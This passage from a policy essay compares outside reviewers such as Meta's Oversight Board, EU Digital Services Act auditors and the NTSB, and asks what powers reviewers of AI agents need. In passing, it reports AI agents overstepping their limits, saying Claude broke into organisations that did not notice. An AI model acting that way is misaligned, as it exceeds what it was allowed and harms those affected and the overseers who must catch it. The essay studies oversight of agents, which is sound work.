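Meta set up the Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* page describes its decisions on individual posts as binding. The Board can only make recommendations on policy, and Meta responds to them within 60 days.

The published success rates for the Oversight Board's recommendations are high, but they combine very different outcomes and can't be compared with the NTSB's 82%. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports a rate of 74% for 317 recommendations, which includes those in progress and those that Meta describes as work it already does. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* reports 80% for 326 recommendations, which includes those whose feasibility Meta has only agreed to explore.

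In its appendix on the second half of 2025, Meta marks 21 of the 89 entries as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long term and two as needing no further updates. Meta can mark a recommendation complete without doing everything the Board asked. In one case, the Board wanted journalists and researchers who had lost access to CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking what spreads on Facebook, to get quick access to its replacement. The Board's criterion was that Meta provide a full list of the previous users and show that it had admitted at least 75% of them within three weeks. Meta declined to share the list, citing privacy, described improvements to its application process, and marked the recommendation complete.

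Another recommendation called for a survey in which at least 75% of users said they could continue their research with the replacement. Meta marked that one complete too, citing a public list of product updates. The Board had set a measurable test in advance, as a good reviewer should, but Meta itself declared the work finished. The equivalent at the retailer would be letting the head of customer operations decide whether the payment block works.

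Some of the Oversight Board's recommendations to Meta have helped users. The Board asked for clearer notices when Meta removes a post at a government's request, and the share of people notified then rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over a year (Turner, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, 2026). Meta had little reason to resist this change. When Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, the Board could only respond afterwards, and it made 17 recommendations in April (The Star, *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*, 2025). Looking back on its first five years, the Board acknowledged that its work had been frustrating at times (Dawn, *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*).

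The Board also depends on Meta for money. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) mentions an earlier commitment of at least $30 million a year. Multi-year funding gives the Board some protection, but Meta decides whether to renew it.

### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Article 37 gives the auditors access to all relevant data and premises, and requires the company to answer their questions. It also bars them from selling the company other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit, and from accepting a fee that depends on the result.

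If the auditors' opinion is anything less than positive, the platform has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry out their recommendations. It must give reasons for rejecting any recommendation and describe the alternatives it has chosen. This is a duty to comply or explain, backed by a regulator. The European Commission receives the reports and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

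Of the five bodies, these auditors come closest to having all of these powers on paper, but it is hard to say what their audits have changed. Platforms publish reports on what they intend to do, and the next year's auditors can check whether they did it. But when a platform changes something, the cause may be the audit, a Commission investigation or the platform's own plans. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from a case it had opened two years earlier, before any auditor had reported. We can't tell from this evidence whether the audits make platforms safer. The Commission could make this easier to test by publishing a list of recommendations and their outcomes, as the NTSB does.

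### Is a reviewer without these powers weak?

Five cases can't prove a general rule. They are in different industries, and their success rates measure different things. A reviewer can also get a high acceptance rate by recommending only easy changes.

*Null Compliance* and the Comptroller's audit support the claim best. New York's agency had poor information, no pass mark, no deadline for repairs and little apparent interest in using the powers it had. Three years later, nobody can show that the law has reduced discrimination. The DMV had a much stronger remedy, but poor information delayed its use. The Oversight Board's binding decisions on single posts are followed much more reliably than its nonbinding policy recommendations.

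The NTSB is the main evidence against the claim that reviewers need the power to order remedies. It has never had that power, and most of its recommendations still lead to changes it considers acceptable. But it works alongside institutions that can force changes. The FAA can ground aircraft, other regulators can give orders to railways and pipeline companies, and Congress can change the law.

A series of train fires in Pennsylvania shows how an investigator that can only make recommendations can be backed by a regulator that can give orders. In February 2025, a railcar run by SEPTA, Philadelphia's transit authority, caught fire with passengers on board. Four more fires followed in the same type of railcar, two of them after SEPTA had tried to reduce the risk. After investigating the fires, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations on 30 September. The next day, the Federal Railroad Administration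 issued an emergency order that required SEPTA to inspect the cars.

One body can therefore investigate and another enforce, provided the enforcer has to respond to the investigator. The enforcer can still refuse to act, as the 186 resisted recommendations at the Department of Transportation show.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) offers some broader evidence on information access. It lists disputes over algorithms at work, with how much evidence the complainants could get and whether they won a remedy. A case about software that rejected older applicants had full access and settled for $365,000. Uber drivers who challenged the loss of their accounts had no access and won nothing, but they had to go to private arbitration, which could explain both the lack of access and the outcome. The list also counts New York's hiring audits as a case with full access and a remedy, which is hard to reconcile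 with what the Comptroller found. Better access probably helps people win, but this list can't show how much.

### The case against strong powers

A reviewer who can give orders will sometimes give a wrong one. The DMV's suspension had no end date, so a company in Cruise's position could lose months of business over a misunderstanding about a video. The usual safeguard is a quick appeal to someone else. When the FAA suspends a pilot's licence in an emergency, the pilot must stop flying at once but can ask an NTSB judge to review whether there really was an emergency. Pilots and others filed nine such petitions in 2025, and the judges granted one. The low success rate could mean that the FAA is usually right or that the test is hard to meet.

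A company has more reason to befriend, hire or lobby a reviewer who can shut down its product than one who can only publish a report. This risk of capture is a serious objection to giving reviewers such power, but weak reviewers are also at risk. Meta funds the Oversight Board, and employers in New York choose and pay their own auditors. Changing who appoints and pays the reviewer makes more sense than removing the reviewer's powers. Congress took this approach in 1974, when it separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation, whose agencies the NTSB often has to criticise.

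The best argument for separating investigation from enforcement is that witnesses may say less to a reviewer who can punish them. In aviation, federal law goes further and bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The objection matters less for agents than for aircraft in one respect, because an existing transcript stays the same whoever asks for it. But a company that fears punishment can log less or choose not to search its old runs. *Null Compliance* calls this deliberate ignorance and argues that employers in New York had strong reasons for it. A reviewer with strong remedies therefore also needs rules that require the company to keep records and search them.

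Finally, companies may volunteer less information. METR's investigators worried that a harsh report on OpenAI would keep other companies from inviting outsiders in. Aviation deals with a similar fear by protecting people who report themselves. Pilots can send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. AI companies could get similar protection for promptly reporting their agents' misbehaviour. It should reduce the penalty but not the duty to repair the harm or compensate people. Local Law 144 offered employers no such protection when they published a bad result.

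This objection also overestimates voluntary disclosure, which often doesn't work well. Cruise says it volunteered the video, and the DMV still missed the most important fact in it. OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened. A reviewer may lose more than it gains by giving up the power to demand evidence in order to keep a company's goodwill.

### How far the lessons apply to agents

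Aircraft investigators have two big advantages over reviewers of AI agents. A plane crash is obvious, but the organisations that Claude broke into did not notice the break-ins. The law also requires airliners to carry recorders built to survive a crash. The NTSB received 478 recording devices from all kinds of vehicles in 2025. An agent's log may be incomplete even if a reviewer can subpoena it. The NTSB's success therefore supports requiring independent records for agents, but it may exaggerate what a power to compel evidence would achieve without them.

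If the company has kept an agent's model and settings, investigators can replay its run as often as they like, changing one detail at a time. Investigators of a plane crash can't do this, so a good investigation of an agent could establish causes faster than most accident investigations do.

The NTSB's pace would be far too slow for reviewing AI agents. A recommendation that takes several years to close is still useful when the aircraft flies for 30. But the version of a model that caused a problem may be out of use within a year, and its successor may have the same fault or a new one. If a recommendation stayed open for three years, the retailer's agent would issue more than a million refunds in that time.

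The DMV can suspend the permit a driverless car needs to carry passengers. This power is hard to copy for other AI agents because most need no permit. The closest equivalent is often the power to suspend a credential, such as the refund agent's access to the payment system. That works less well against an AI company's internal agents, which may run on systems that nobody outside the company can switch off.

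Hiring software is probably the closest match to ordinary business agents. *Null Compliance* explains that most employers rent their tools, and that neither they nor their auditors can usually see the vendor's training data or how the tool works inside. The city placed the duties on employers, partly because it had no authority over vendors based elsewhere. The retailer is in the same position with its model's developer, so a law that made only the retailer responsible would leave its auditors with the same lack of access.

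The Oversight Board's experience also applies to reviewers of AI agents. Putting one post back doesn't change the rule or the software that removed it, and recovering one bad refund doesn't stop an agent from issuing the next. If a reviewer's decisions bind only in individual cases, the agent could repeat the same mistake a thousand times a day even if every decision were carried out.
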